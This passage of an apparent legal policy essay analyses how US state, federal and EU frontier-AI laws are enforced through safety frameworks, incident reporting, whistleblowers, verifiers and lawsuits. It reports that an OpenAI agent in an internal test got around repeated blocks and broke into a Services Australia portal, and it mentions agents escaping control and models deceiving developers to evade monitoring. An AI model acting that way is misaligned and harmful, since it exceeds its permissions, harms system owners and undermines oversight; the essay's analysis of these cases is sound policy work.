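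New York's replacement law, the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, has nearly the same triggers and no ban on unreasonable risk. Its wording is slightly more demanding than California's. A developer in New York must describe "in detail" how it "handles" each subject, while one in California must describe how it "approaches" each subject. A New York court could use those words to reject a vague framework, but not a detailed one with bad rules.

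Illinois followed the same model in SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) identifies an annual independent audit as the main addition. Under the engrossed bill, a version printed before final passage, the state can also penalize a company for failing to get one. The auditor checks whether the company has complied with the law, which requires it to follow its framework but doesn't require the framework to be good. Senator Mary Edly-Allen, the law's sponsor, said that it was about safeguards "before a preventable catastrophe occurs", according to the Illinois Senate Democrats. The law does let the state act before a catastrophe, but the company decides what the safeguards are.

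A short addition to the text would change this. Another Illinois bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*, would require a large frontier developer to write its safety plan so that, "if successfully implemented, it would prevent unreasonable catastrophic risk". The bill would also forbid the developer to use or deploy a model that posed such a risk.

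Without a standard of this kind, a law that penalizes companies for breaking their promises gives them a reason to promise less. A developer that commits to waiting for approval from two outside laboratories breaks the law if it releases a model after hearing from only one, while a developer that commits to "considering outside views where appropriate" can hardly break it. All three states let a company weaken its framework later if it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days, and none requires the justification to be good. Publication imposes some discipline, since journalists, customers and employees can compare a company's framework with those of its rivals. But that is probably not enough to stop a company from adopting a weak framework when a safeguard costs $600 million.

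The European Union's AI Act combines procedure with a duty to reduce risk. It requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a category presumed to include any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, to evaluate and secure these models, report serious incidents, and "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level". This last duty concerns the risk itself, so a provider cannot satisfy it just by following a document of its own. The Act does not state how far a provider must reduce the risk, which leaves much of the detail to codes of practice, technical standards and the European Commission's AI Office. The Commission can fine a provider that breaks these rules intentionally or negligently, without having to prove harm.

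### Weighing benefits against catastrophic risk

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in July, gives the most detailed standard for judging a risk. Under the bill, mitigation is acceptable if it is "adequate to ensure that the anticipated benefits of a frontier model" outweigh its catastrophic risk. The comparison must account for the probability and magnitude of both.

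Let *B* be a model's expected benefits, *p* the probability of a catastrophe and *h* the harm it would do. Under a literal reading of the definition, the model's safeguards are acceptable if *B* is greater than *ph*. A negligence court would usually ask instead whether the missing precaution would have cost less than the expected harm it would have prevented.

The two tests can produce different results. Suppose the model with the 90 percent limit has expected benefits of $50 billion and, without the safeguard, a 2 percent chance of causing the $100 billion catastrophe. Its expected harm is $2 billion, so it passes the federal test. But the safeguard would prevent $1 billion of that harm for $600 million, so a careful developer would have installed it. Read literally, the federal test lets a developer leave more avoidable danger in place when its model is more useful.

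The federal test is stricter than a duty of reasonable care for a model of little value. A model with expected benefits of $500 million fails the test if it still carries $1 billion of expected harm after its developer has taken every worthwhile precaution. A duty of reasonable care might lead to the same result, since a careful company would not release such a model, but courts are more used to asking what precaution a defendant omitted than whether it should have abandoned the activity. A bill that required developers to pass both tests would avoid the weakness of each. The definition also leaves open whose benefits count, including whether the developer's own profits do.

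In any case, the balance has little direct legal force. The bill has two tiers of duties, depending on the size of the company:

- A large developer, with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years, would have to publish a framework, follow it and have an outside auditor check that it did.
- A very large developer, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period, would also have to hire an independent verifier licensed by the Commerce Department. The verifier would assess whether the company's safeguards met the definition of acceptable mitigation.

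The U.S. House of Representatives bill would penalize companies that neglect these duties, for instance by not hiring a verifier or by refusing it access. It would not penalize a company merely because its model fails the balance. After a bad assessment, the developer would have to describe its planned response, and the verifier would give an opinion on whether that response was adequate. If the failure posed an imminent catastrophic risk, the verifier would have to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce, who could restrict the model by emergency order. A developer that disobeyed the order would face a penalty.

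SB 1047 would have let the attorney general seek an injunction against any unreasonable risk, but a fine would have required actual or imminent harm. Under the FRONTIER Act, by contrast, the government would have no clear power to order better safeguards until the danger was imminent.

### A weak framework, faithfully followed

If a court agreed that the risk was unreasonable, the developer with the 90 percent limit would have violated SB 1047 twice, by writing an inadequate protocol and by releasing the model. The state could have compared the developer's limit with its competitors' limits and asked a court to order the safeguard. It could have sought the main penalty only by showing that the danger was imminent. Under the RAISE Act as introduced, the release would also have been a violation, and the state could have sought a penalty immediately.

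In contrast, following a weak framework does not in itself violate any of the three state laws as they now stand, with two partial exceptions. First, a developer that publicly calls its limit safe while its researchers tell management that it isn't may have made a misleading statement about how it manages catastrophic risk. All three laws excuse statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, so this exception would apply to a cynical company but not to a sincerely overconfident one. Second, a company whose framework is too thin to really describe the required subjects has not published a compliant document. A numerical limit on a named test probably satisfies that requirement, even if badly chosen.

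The EU's AI Office could argue that a provider failed to mitigate a systemic risk by leaving out a worthwhile safeguard. Under the FRONTIER Act, the result would depend on regulations that do not yet exist. The bill would give the Commerce Department 180 days to set minimum requirements for frameworks. If those rules required a stricter limit, the developer would probably be in violation, though the bill does not expressly set a penalty for breaking them.

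| Law or bill | Is this a violation? | Can the state penalize it without harm? | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | Yes | Only if the danger is imminent | Vetoed in 2024 |
| RAISE Act, as introduced | Yes | Yes | Revised, then replaced |
| SB 53 | No | No | In force |
| RAISE Act, as amended | No | No | Starts 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | No | No | Starts 1 January 2027, with the framework duty a year later |
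| EU AI Act | Possibly | Yes, if it is a violation | In force |
| FRONTIER Act | Only if the framework breaks federal minimum rules | Probably, if it is a violation | Pending |

### What is in force, and what may replace it

California's law has applied since January 2026. New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law on 6 July 2026. Its disclosure and whistleblower rules also start in January 2027, but the duties to have a framework and an audit start in January 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The firm argues that the three states have in effect created a national standard, because the leading developers operate in all of them. If so, the standard is procedural, and none of the three laws makes creating an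 unreasonable risk a violation in itself. In the EU, the duties for models with systemic risk have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine their providers since August 2026.

The FRONTIER Act has not passed either chamber. If it is still pending when the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse, and its supporters will have to reintroduce it in the new Congress, possibly with different definitions. The same is true of any Senate bill that contains the duty of care that negotiators discussed in September.

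If Congress enacted the bill's current text, states could not enforce laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on developers concerning risk disclosure, outside auditing or incident reporting. Such obligations make up most of the three state laws. The list does not include a general ban on creating unreasonable risk, so a state could argue that it remained free to enact one, although a developer would surely reply that any such ban regulates the same subject.

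### Clear rules or an open-ended duty

Companies object to open-ended duties partly because they want to know what the law forbids before the state punishes them. American courts share this concern for fair notice and can refuse to enforce a law that is too vague for people to understand, although they accept more vagueness in civil rules for businesses than in criminal law. A developer can check its framework against SB 53's ten subjects in an afternoon, but predicting whether a court will later consider a 90 percent limit unreasonable is much harder.

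The objection is weaker than it might seem, because negligence law has always required "reasonable care" without listing what that involves. Drivers and surgeons live with this uncertainty, but they can look to professional customs and many decided cases, while a frontier developer has few customs and no decided cases. The lack of guidance is a good reason for caution about large penalties in a law's early years. It is a weaker reason for having no duty, since courts cannot develop guidance until the duty exists.

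Clear rules also lead to fewer mistakes, and mistakes weaken deterrence. Suppose courts wrongly clear 2 percent of violators and wrongly penalize 2 percent of compliant companies under a procedural rule, but 20 percent of each under an unreasonable-risk rule. With certain detection, the formula from Polinsky and Shavell implies that a $1 billion penalty deters violations that save up to $960 million under the first rule and $600 million under the second. However, the procedural rule only deters companies from breaking their promises. The developer with the 90 percent limit broke none, so the penalty gives it no reason to install the safeguard.

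One way to combine the two approaches is to give notice through a court order. Under SB 1047, a developer that was merely careless would have faced an injunction. Once a court had ordered it to install a particular safeguard, it could hardly claim not to know what the law required. But an injunction alone gives a company little reason to be careful beforehand. If the worst outcome is a court order to buy the $600 million safeguard later, the company loses almost nothing by waiting to see whether anyone notices that it is missing.

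Regulators could instead write minimum standards for frameworks, as the FRONTIER Act proposes, and update them every year. Developers would then have clear rules about substance as well as procedure. This depends on officials who understand the models well enough to choose the right limits and can revise them as quickly as the models improve. Comparing a company's framework with those of its competitors requires less expertise, but it fails if all the frameworks are weak.

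A legislature could also keep the open-ended duty but penalize only obvious breaches, such as omitting a $1 million precaution that every competitor takes. Few companies could complain that they had no warning, but they could omit many expensive safeguards without penalty, perhaps including the $600 million one.

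## Finding out that a developer is creating unreasonable risk

Enforcers usually learn about an accident from the people it injured. If a developer has endangered the public without hurting anyone, enforcers need another source. For the developer with the 90 percent limit, the evidence would all be inside the company, in test results, messages about where to put the limit, and perhaps a researcher's warning that 90 percent was too high.

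How well a penalty deters developers depends on how often the state finds violations. Suppose the penalty for leaving out the $600 million safeguard is $1 billion, but the state discovers only 40 percent of omissions. Skipping the safeguard then costs the developer $400 million on average, which is less than the safeguard costs, so the developer skips it. The same penalty would work if the state found more than 60 percent of omissions. A legislature could raise the penalty instead, but no higher than the company can pay.

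### Mandatory incident reports

Under California's SB 53, a frontier developer must report any "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell the police or another suitable authority. In the text that Counsel Stack reproduces, the office's reporting form covers only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of a model. Members of the public can also report incidents, but the office doesn't have to review their reports as it does the developers'.

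The definition of an incident excludes most near misses. Unauthorized access to a model's weights or loss of control over a model counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* lists two other categories: harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized, and a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Of these, only deception can qualify before anyone has suffered harm. The worm that stopped on the first outside machine would probably not be reportable, and neither would most of the 80 or more occasions when OpenAI lost control of agents, if nobody was injured.

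Other bills cover more. The Illinois bill that would forbid unreasonable catastrophic risk covers a loss of control that hurts nobody, but only if it reveals a materially greater catastrophic risk. The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in July, covers any loss of control.

| Law or bill | Must a developer report a loss of control that hurts nobody? | Usual deadline | When the time starts |
|---|---|---|---|
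| SB 53 | Only if it involves deception that increases catastrophic risk | 15 days | On discovery |
| Illinois bill on unreasonable risk | If it shows increased catastrophic risk | 15 days | On discovery |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | Yes | 72 hours | When the developer has facts supporting a reasonable belief |

SB 1047 also had a 72-hour deadline, and Wharton's *SB 53* counts the longer period among the concessions that helped its successor pass.

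A developer can weaken all these duties by deciding that an event does not qualify. Outsiders will rarely be able to challenge the decision, because California exempts incident reports from its public records law. The Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual summary, but only with anonymized and aggregated information. The first is due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. The public could learn from such a summary that four incidents occurred, but not that one company had all four.

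### Eighty-four days in Australia

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal belonging to Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI had asked the agent to research public spending on medicine as part of an internal test. The agent was an internal model without the safeguards of the public versions, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on almost 100 pages of government emails and text messages. The agent got around repeated blocks and retrieved public and non-public files. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent saw patient records.

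| Date in 2026 | What happened | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 18 June (19 June in Australia) | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the breach by this date | 55 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 84 |
| 11 September | The agency's security staff find the email | 85 |
| 15 September | They confirm the weakness and take the portal offline | 89 |
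| 19 September | The prime minister's office and the AI Safety Institute learn of it | 93 |

OpenAI attributed the delay after it discovered the breach to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, later told a parliamentary inquiry that the company should have informed those affected much sooner, even with partial information. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that he also agreed the breach might never have become known without the email. Services Australia had not noticed the break-in for twelve weeks.

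SB 53 probably did not apply, since nobody was injured. If it had, its 15-day limit would have expired by 27 August, two weeks before OpenAI sent the email. A 72-hour limit would have expired by 15 August. Neither limit would have shortened the 55 days before OpenAI found the breach. Under SB 53, the report would have gone to California. The statute lets state officials pass reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies, but it does not mention foreign governments or the owners of a hacked system.

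OpenAI also had a voluntary reporting policy. On 16 September it published a framework for disclosing misaligned behaviour (actions by a model that its users did not intend), along with six incident reports, which did not include the Medicare breach. According to Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*, OpenAI puts cases affecting third parties on a "Slow Track" for security reasons. There is a good reason to delay publication, because announcing an unrepaired weakness would reveal it to other attackers. That reason does not apply to a private warning, which lets the victim repair the weakness sooner.

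The government was responsible for some of the delay. OpenAI had written to a public mailbox that staff checked once a day, and Services Australia initially rated the incident as low in impact. A 24-hour reporting deadline would achieve little if reports went to a mailbox like that one. The Australian government is now considering mandatory reporting of AI-related cybersecurity incidents, which OpenAI says it would welcome.

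### Near misses and incidents nobody looked for

The FRONTIER Act's 72-hour period begins when a developer "learns facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred, so a company could not do as OpenAI did and wait for a full investigation. But it could avoid learning the facts, and it would have a reason to if the law penalized a company only for what it knew.

Searching for past incidents is also expensive. In the week before the inquiry's hearing, OpenAI said its search was costing more than $500,000 a day, according to Information Age. The search uses about 7,000 dedicated processors and covers around 50 petabytes of data. Two days of it cost more than the $1 million maximum penalty under SB 53 for failing to report an incident. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites research on Japan's nuclear industry that found a habit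 of "strategic overlooking" before the 2011 Fukushima disaster, in which companies and officials followed formal procedures while ignoring uncomfortable knowledge.

The FRONTIER Act is under revision, and the new version could remove this incentive by also covering incidents that a developer should have known about. A court would then ask when a careful company would have found the breach. If reasonable monitoring would have revealed the Medicare break-in within a week, a 72-hour deadline would have ended on 28 June, regardless of what OpenAI knew. Companies would have a reason to search their records promptly, since ignorance would no longer excuse a late report.

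Accidents are too rare to provide much evidence, but near misses should be much more common. If the reporting duty covered them too, a regulator with several years of reports could learn which kinds of test environment tend to fail and whether one developer has more trouble than its rivals. A court deciding whether a safeguard was worth its cost would also have some real incidents to consider.

Deciding what counts as a near miss is difficult. OpenAI's review covered billions of agent runs. If one in a million runs included a blocked attempt to do something forbidden, each billion runs would produce a thousand reports, most of them about safeguards that had worked. A narrower rule might require a report only if the model got past a safeguard and reached something outside its authorized environment. That would cover the failed worm but not an agent that asked for a password and didn't get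 it.

### Making it worthwhile to report

Suppose the penalty for a violation is $2 billion and the state would discover 40 percent of violations without a report from the developer. A developer that knows about its own violation would pay $800 million on average if it stayed silent and the full $2 billion if it reported, so a company that considers only money would stay silent.

Now suppose the law reduces the penalty to $790 million for a company that reports itself before the state begins to investigate. Reporting now costs slightly less than staying silent, but a violation still costs almost as much as before. A developer still installs the safeguard if it costs $600 million, but if it costs $900 million, the developer leaves it out, reports the omission and pays the reduced penalty. The state no longer has to investigate that company and can concentrate on those that stayed silent. It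 can also order repairs before anyone is hurt.

If the state detects a fraction *q* of violations and the full penalty is *f*, companies will report their own violations only if the penalty for doing so is below *qf*. This discount saves money on enforcement, but it cannot make up for poor detection. If the state would find only 5 percent of violations and the full penalty is $2 billion, a company will report a violation only if the penalty is below $100 million, which is too little to persuade it to buy a $600 million safeguard.

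A legislature could penalize concealment instead of offering a discount for reporting. If the chance of detection were 40 percent, it would have to add $3 billion to the $2 billion penalty to make the expected cost of concealment equal the cost of reporting. Few companies could be sure of being able to pay that much, and a court might hesitate to impose it on a company that had honestly misunderstood the reporting rule.

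SB 53 offers no discount for reporting and no large penalty for concealment. It does not penalize carelessness itself, so reporting an incident does not automatically lead to a fine. But its reporting section does not stop the attorney general from using a report against the company that filed it, for instance in a lawsuit under another law. If the chance of detection is 40 percent, a company that fails to report an incident would pay at most $400,000 on average in fines under SB 53. A company that expects to lose more than this in lawsuits and lost business by reporting has a financial reason to hide the incident, unless being caught would also ruin its reputation.

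American aviation deals with the problem partly by separating the people who collect reports from the people who punish violations. Pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics can report safety problems confidentially to NASA, which removes identifying details before sharing the reports. The Federal Aviation Administration, which enforces the rules, generally waives penalties for people who promptly report their unintentional violations. The protection does not cover accidents or crimes.

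A confidential reporting scheme like the one for pilots would suit an AI engineer who gave an agent the wrong permissions and noticed before it did any damage. It would be less suitable for a company that deliberately set its limit at 90 percent to save $600 million. Confidentiality would also be harder to maintain than in aviation, where thousands of pilots could have made the same mistake, because a description of an unusual model and its test environment might identify one of five companies. A scheme for AI would probably work best if it accepted reports from individuals, including contractors, and left companies to report under the ordinary rules.

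### Summaries of internal risk assessments

Large developers must also send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. These are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer specifies in writing (National Law Review, *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks*, 2026). The FRONTIER Act would require similar summaries for the federal government. Kierans and colleagues warn that companies may use their strongest models internally for long periods without regulators knowing. California's summaries could give the state some warning before a model is released.

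The developer decides what to assess and how to summarize it. According to a California Legislature analysis, SB 53 "does not prescribe any particular standards for these disclosures". If the company with the 90 percent limit had used its model internally, it could have truthfully reported that the model scored 85 percent and was within the limit. A less experienced official at the state agency would see that the model had passed its test, while an expert might realize that a careful company would have set the limit at 50 percent.

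The agency must also have someone who can follow up, because otherwise a developer can satisfy the duty with a vague summary that contains nothing false. LawAI notes that the Office of Emergency Services has no clear power to make a company change its behaviour, and recommends that both the office and the attorney general obtain specialist expertise.

### Employees and contractors

An employee can reveal things that a company would leave out of its reports, such as a manager's decision to ignore a warning. California protects employees who tell a public authority about a violation of law if they have reasonable cause to believe it occurred. Such violations include a developer's failure to report an incident or to follow its own framework.

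Employees who report dangers that break no law have narrower protection. SB 53 covers only employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents", and they must reasonably believe that a catastrophic risk creates a specific and substantial danger to the public. LawAI thinks this group might include most employees whose work relates to safety, or only part of a company's safety team, and courts may have to decide which. An ordinary programmer who thinks the 90 percent limit is reckless may have no protection, because a weak limit does not violate SB 53.

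Contractors have less protection than employees. Developers often hire them to test models for dangerous abilities, but the whistleblower rules in California's SB 53 cover only employees. A contractor who worked full-time for one company for a long period might persuade a court that she was really an employee. The law would not protect an outside evaluation firm from retaliation if it discovered a serious danger. A developer could therefore reduce the number of protected people who know about a problem by giving sensitive tests to outsiders or keeping results within a small team.

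The legal threshold for catastrophic risk may also discourage reports. LawAI points out that an employee who foresees 49 deaths cannot rely on the protection for catastrophic risk, because deaths and injuries meet the threshold only if they affect more than 50 people in a single incident. A worried researcher is unlikely to know how many people a new model might kill, and she could lose her job if a court thought her estimate unreasonable. New York's general whistleblower law, by contrast, can protect someone who reports a significant danger to even one person.

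If a developer retaliates against a whistleblower, the state can fine it up to $10,000, a trivial sum for a company with more than $500 million in revenue. The whistleblower can also sue for damages and seek a quick court order, which is a more serious threat. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, give the person who used it monthly updates on their response, and report to the board every quarter. In a team of six, colleagues may still be able to guess who made the report. But the board reports create a record that senior managers knew about the danger, which an enforcer could use later.

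A law against unreasonable risk would widen this protection without changing the whistleblower rules. If deploying a model with a reckless limit were itself a violation, employees could report it as one whenever they had reasonable cause to suspect it. The legislature would still have to extend protection to contractors.

### Choosing and paying the verifier

An independent verifier can look for problems without waiting for an employee to take a risk. Under the U.S. House of Representatives bill, only the licensed verifier would be likely to object to the 90 percent limit, because the auditor would find only that the company had followed it.

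The July text has rules to keep these outsiders independent. An auditor and a developer could not have financial interests in each other, and the auditor's pay could not depend on its findings. A verifier would have to show its independence from the AI industry before it received a licence. At least every six months, it would send its reports to the government and the developer at the same time, so that the developer could not hold back a bad one.

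The developer would still choose and pay the verifier. This gives verifiers a reason to be lenient even if no contract mentions results, because a developer may not rehire a verifier that criticizes it. The problem is worse when there are only a few customers. A firm that verified two of five very large developers might lose half its income if one of them left. Developers could also ask prospective verifiers about their methods and hire whichever seemed least demanding.

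Under the bill, the government could revoke a verifier's licence if a model the verifier had verified had inadequate safeguards. The verifier could keep its licence by proving that it had identified the problem and recommended a sufficient remedy that the developer failed to carry out. This gives verifiers a good reason to record problems. But the threat works only if someone else discovers the inadequate safeguards, and officials who could do that reliably would need verifiers less.

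The Commerce Department could instead assign verifiers to developers, perhaps by lottery, and pay them from a common fund that all the developers pay into. A second team could repeat some of the tests, and the department could pay more to verifiers whose results proved accurate. A verifier would then have little to gain from pleasing a particular company. The main disadvantage is that a lottery might send a firm that specializes in biological weapons risks to examine a model whose greatest danger was hacking. Choosing at random among verifiers with the right expertise would reduce this problem, if there were enough of them.

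An independent verifier is of little use without access to the developer's records, staff and systems. The bill would entitle verifiers to this access, with documents unredacted, and require them to describe any material limits on what they could see. Developers could impose reasonable security rules, and could even forbid ordinary auditors to take notes or copy documents. Some restrictions are sensible, because an outsider who copies a model's weights creates a new risk of theft. But a company could also use restrictions to make a thorough examination slow and difficult, so regulators should treat repeated complaints about access as a warning sign in themselves.

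### Government tests and demands for information

Governments can also test models themselves. Public institutes in the United States and Britain examine some models before release, with the developers' agreement. Their tests can show that a model is good at hacking or that users can easily defeat its safeguards, but not which precautions the company considered and rejected. A developer could also submit a different version from the one it later uses. Tests of OpenAI's public models might have revealed little about the agent that entered the Medicare portal, because that agent lacked the public models' usual safeguards.

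Testing may become harder as models improve. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which supports mandatory audits, told the Associated Press that it is getting harder to understand why models act as they do. According to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), leading proposals in Congress include continuous independent evaluation and mandatory incident reports.

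An enforcer can use a subpoena, a legal demand for documents or testimony, to learn what people inside a company knew. It might obtain the messages in which managers discussed the 90 percent limit, or an early draft of the framework with a limit of 50 percent. Such documents are often better evidence of carelessness than anything a company publishes. But an enforcer needs some reason to investigate and some idea of what to request. A developer can also object in court, hand over millions of irrelevant pages, or claim that conversations with its lawyers are confidential.

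A developer can also avoid documenting dangerous results. If its managers discuss them only in person, it will have less to hand over than a company that keeps careful minutes, although the careful company may be safer. A duty to keep records would remove this advantage. Kierans and colleagues describe how aviation software standards require documentation throughout a program's life, which lets authorities inspect how its makers developed and tested it. An AI law could similarly require developers to record why they chose each limit and which safeguards they rejected.

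The European Union has the broadest powers of this kind. The European Commission can require the provider of a general-purpose model to hand over documents and information. If these are not enough to judge whether the provider has complied, or if the Commission is investigating a systemic risk, its AI Office can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. The office can request the source code or access to the model through a programming interface, and the Commission can fine a provider that refuses. The office could run its own hacking test on a model that scored 85 percent and ask the provider to justify the limit.

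These powers depend on staff who know what to ask for and can judge the answers. They may also not cover a model that a company uses only internally, because the AI Act's duties generally apply to models that providers place on the European market.

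## Deciding who may bring the case

Evidence that a developer has created an unreasonable risk is of little use unless someone has the right to take it to court. Victims have that right after an accident, but before any harm occurs, a legislature has to give it to someone else. The main candidates are a state attorney general, a federal agency, the European Union's AI Office, private citizens, and whistleblowers who sue on the government's behalf.

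| Who sues | Source of authority | Must they show an injury? | Likely failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| State attorney general | State law, or a federal law that lets states enforce it | Not when enforcing state law | Too few experts, and priorities that change with elections |
| Federal agency or Justice Department | Act of Congress | No | Political control |
| EU AI Office | AI Act | No | Too few experts, and diplomatic pressure |
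| Private citizens | A statute that lets citizens sue | Yes in federal court; state rules vary | Nobody qualifies, or too many people sue |
| Whistleblowers suing for the government | A statute that lets them sue in its name | Not one of their own | Suits brought, or delayed, for the reward |

### Why private plaintiffs need an injury

Article III of the US Constitution allows federal courts to decide only "cases" and "controversies". Anyone who sues in federal court must therefore have standing, a personal stake in the result. The plaintiff must show that she has suffered a real injury or soon will, that the defendant probably caused it, and that a court order would probably remedy it. Injury is the hardest of these to show when a company has created a danger that has not yet caused harm.

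The leading case is the US Supreme Court's *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez* (2021). TransUnion, a credit reporting company, compared consumers' names with a government list of terrorists and other serious criminals. It checked only first and last names, so it flagged thousands of innocent people. A car dealer refused to sell to one of them, Sergio Ramirez, after seeing his report. He sued on behalf of 8,185 people, including himself, and a jury awarded them more than $60 million.

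TransUnion had sent businesses the reports of only 1,853 of these people. The other 6,332 had a misleading alert in a file that no business had seen. The Court held 5–4 that they could not claim damages, even if TransUnion had broken the law and Congress had authorized them to sue. The Court compared the alert to a defamatory letter that its writer leaves in a desk drawer. According to JD Supra's *Supreme Court Addresses Concrete Harm, Limits Standing in FCRA Class Action*, the dissenters objected that the majority had taken away a remedy Congress had expressly provided.

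People endangered by a careless AI developer are in much the same position as the 6,332 class members in *TransUnion v. Ramirez*. They cannot get damages for a risk that has not materialized. They can ask for an injunction, but only if the harm is "sufficiently imminent and substantial".

The Supreme Court set a strict test for how imminent a harm must be before someone can sue in *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013). Lawyers, journalists and human rights groups challenged a surveillance law because they feared that the government would intercept their calls to people abroad. The Court dismissed the case because the injury was not "certainly impending". For that injury to occur, the government would have had to target their contacts, use this law to do so, get a judge's approval, succeed in intercepting the contacts' communications, and pick up the plaintiffs' own calls among them. The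 plaintiffs had also spent money to avoid surveillance, but the Court held that people cannot create standing by paying to avoid a speculative harm. In a footnote, it acknowledged that it had sometimes accepted a "substantial risk" instead, so the exact threshold remains uncertain.

Environmental law gives private citizens more power to sue. Under the Clean Water Act of 1972, people can sue a polluter that may harm their interests after giving 60 days' notice, as Gillman, Graber and Whittington explain in *Friends of the Earth v. Laidlaw Environmental Services*. They can win an injunction and their lawyers' fees, but any civil penalty goes to the federal government.

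In *Laidlaw* (2000), a company had discharged too much mercury into a South Carolina river, and people living nearby had stopped swimming and fishing there. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Pendulum Swings Back*, the Supreme Court let them seek penalties although they had shown only reasonable concern, not physical damage to the environment. The Court reasoned that penalties "deter future violations" (quoted in FindLaw's *Supreme Court Makes Citizen Suits Easier*) and so help nearby residents even though the government keeps the money. *Rekindling an Old Flame* (2000) notes that this reasoning covers ongoing violations. A penalty for a violation that ended before the lawsuit began would not help the plaintiffs in the same way.

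The plaintiffs in *Laidlaw* had already changed how they lived because of mercury entering the river. In *Clapper*, several other people would have had to act before anyone was harmed. Most of the harms people fear from frontier models are closer to the one in *Clapper*.

### A resident who fears a model

Suppose a resident of Sacramento reads a leaked memo showing that the developer with the 90 percent limit chose that limit to avoid paying for the $600 million safeguard. The developer's model has not hurt anyone so far, but she fears that someone will use it to attack the power grid.

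She cannot sue for negligence without an injury, and *TransUnion* rules out damages in federal court for the risk alone. To get a federal injunction, she would have to show that she was in imminent danger. But she would be injured only if a hacker chose this model, attacked this grid and succeeded, and the blackout then hurt her. If each of those four steps had a 10 percent chance of happening once any earlier steps had occurred, her chance of injury would be 1 in 10,000.

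Courts have accepted smaller risks, as her lawyer might point out. In 2006 a federal appeals court let an environmental group challenge a rule on an ozone-depleting chemical because two to four of its nearly 500,000 members could expect to develop skin cancer as a result. That estimate relied on long experience with sunlight and cancer, but the resident has no comparable data, so her 10 percent figures would be guesses.

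Even with standing, the Sacramento resident would need a law that gave her a claim, and no federal AI statute does. Congress could pass one modeled on the Clean Water Act, but it could not excuse her from showing an injury. The US Supreme Court gives the example of a factory that illegally pollutes land in Maine. The landowner can sue, but a woman in Hawaii cannot, even if Congress authorizes her to and offers her money for winning. Without a more direct threat, the Sacramento resident probably could not sue either.

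State courts offer more possibilities because Article III does not bind them. Each state has its own standing rules, and some let people sue over a violation of the law even if they were not personally injured. Businesses take such suits seriously enough that a paper by the Institute for Legal Reform (2022), part of the US Chamber of Commerce, devotes a chapter to defending against "no-injury" lawsuits in state courts. However, the resident has no claim under California's frontier safety law, SB 53, which gives a private right of action only to employees who suffer retaliation, according to the National Law Review. California's consumer law requires private plaintiffs to have lost money or property.

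So she can't realistically bring any of these suits. She can send the memo to the attorney general and hope he acts on it. If she worked for the developer and it fired her for sending it, she might be able to sue, but the case would be mainly about her job rather than the model.

A legislature could let any resident sue in state court, but a careful company might then face many cases over one decision. If each of five courts independently had a 20 percent chance of wrongly penalizing it, the company would have a 67 percent chance of losing at least once. Citizen suits are safer for rules that are easy to check, such as a requirement to publish a framework, than for a general ban on unreasonable risk.

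### Governments enforcing their own laws

A government that sues under its own statute does not have to identify a victim, because courts regard a breach of its law as an injury to the government itself. The *TransUnion* majority justified its limits on private suits by reasoning that the executive branch should decide how aggressively to pursue lawbreakers, since private plaintiffs and their lawyers are not accountable to the public.

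In June 2026 the US Supreme Court confirmed that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, can recover illegal profits without proving that anyone lost money. The defendant, Sripetch, had resisted a demand for $4.1 million by arguing that his victims could not show a quantified loss. According to JURIST's *US Supreme Court clarifies agency powers in pair of new rulings* (2026), the Court held that the remedy depends on what the defendant gained.

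Under SB 53, only California's attorney general can seek civil penalties. This protects developers from many lawsuits, but if the attorney general's office lacks the experts to recognize a violation or has other priorities, nobody else can bring the case. Elections can also change an office's priorities. In November 2026, Democrats gained the attorney general's office in Georgia, Iowa, Kansas, Ohio and Texas, according to Lau and colleagues.

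Public enforcers can also be too friendly to the companies they are supposed to police. Before the citizens in *Laidlaw* could sue, the company asked South Carolina to sue it first, apparently because a state case could block theirs. The Federalist Society's *Standing on the Shoulders of Scrap* recounts that the state signed a complaint written by Laidlaw's lawyer. The state then settled for $100,000 on the last day before the citizens could file. The trial court later found that the state had not pursued the case diligently, and let the citizens' suit continue. It also found that Laidlaw had gained about $1.1 million by breaking its permit.

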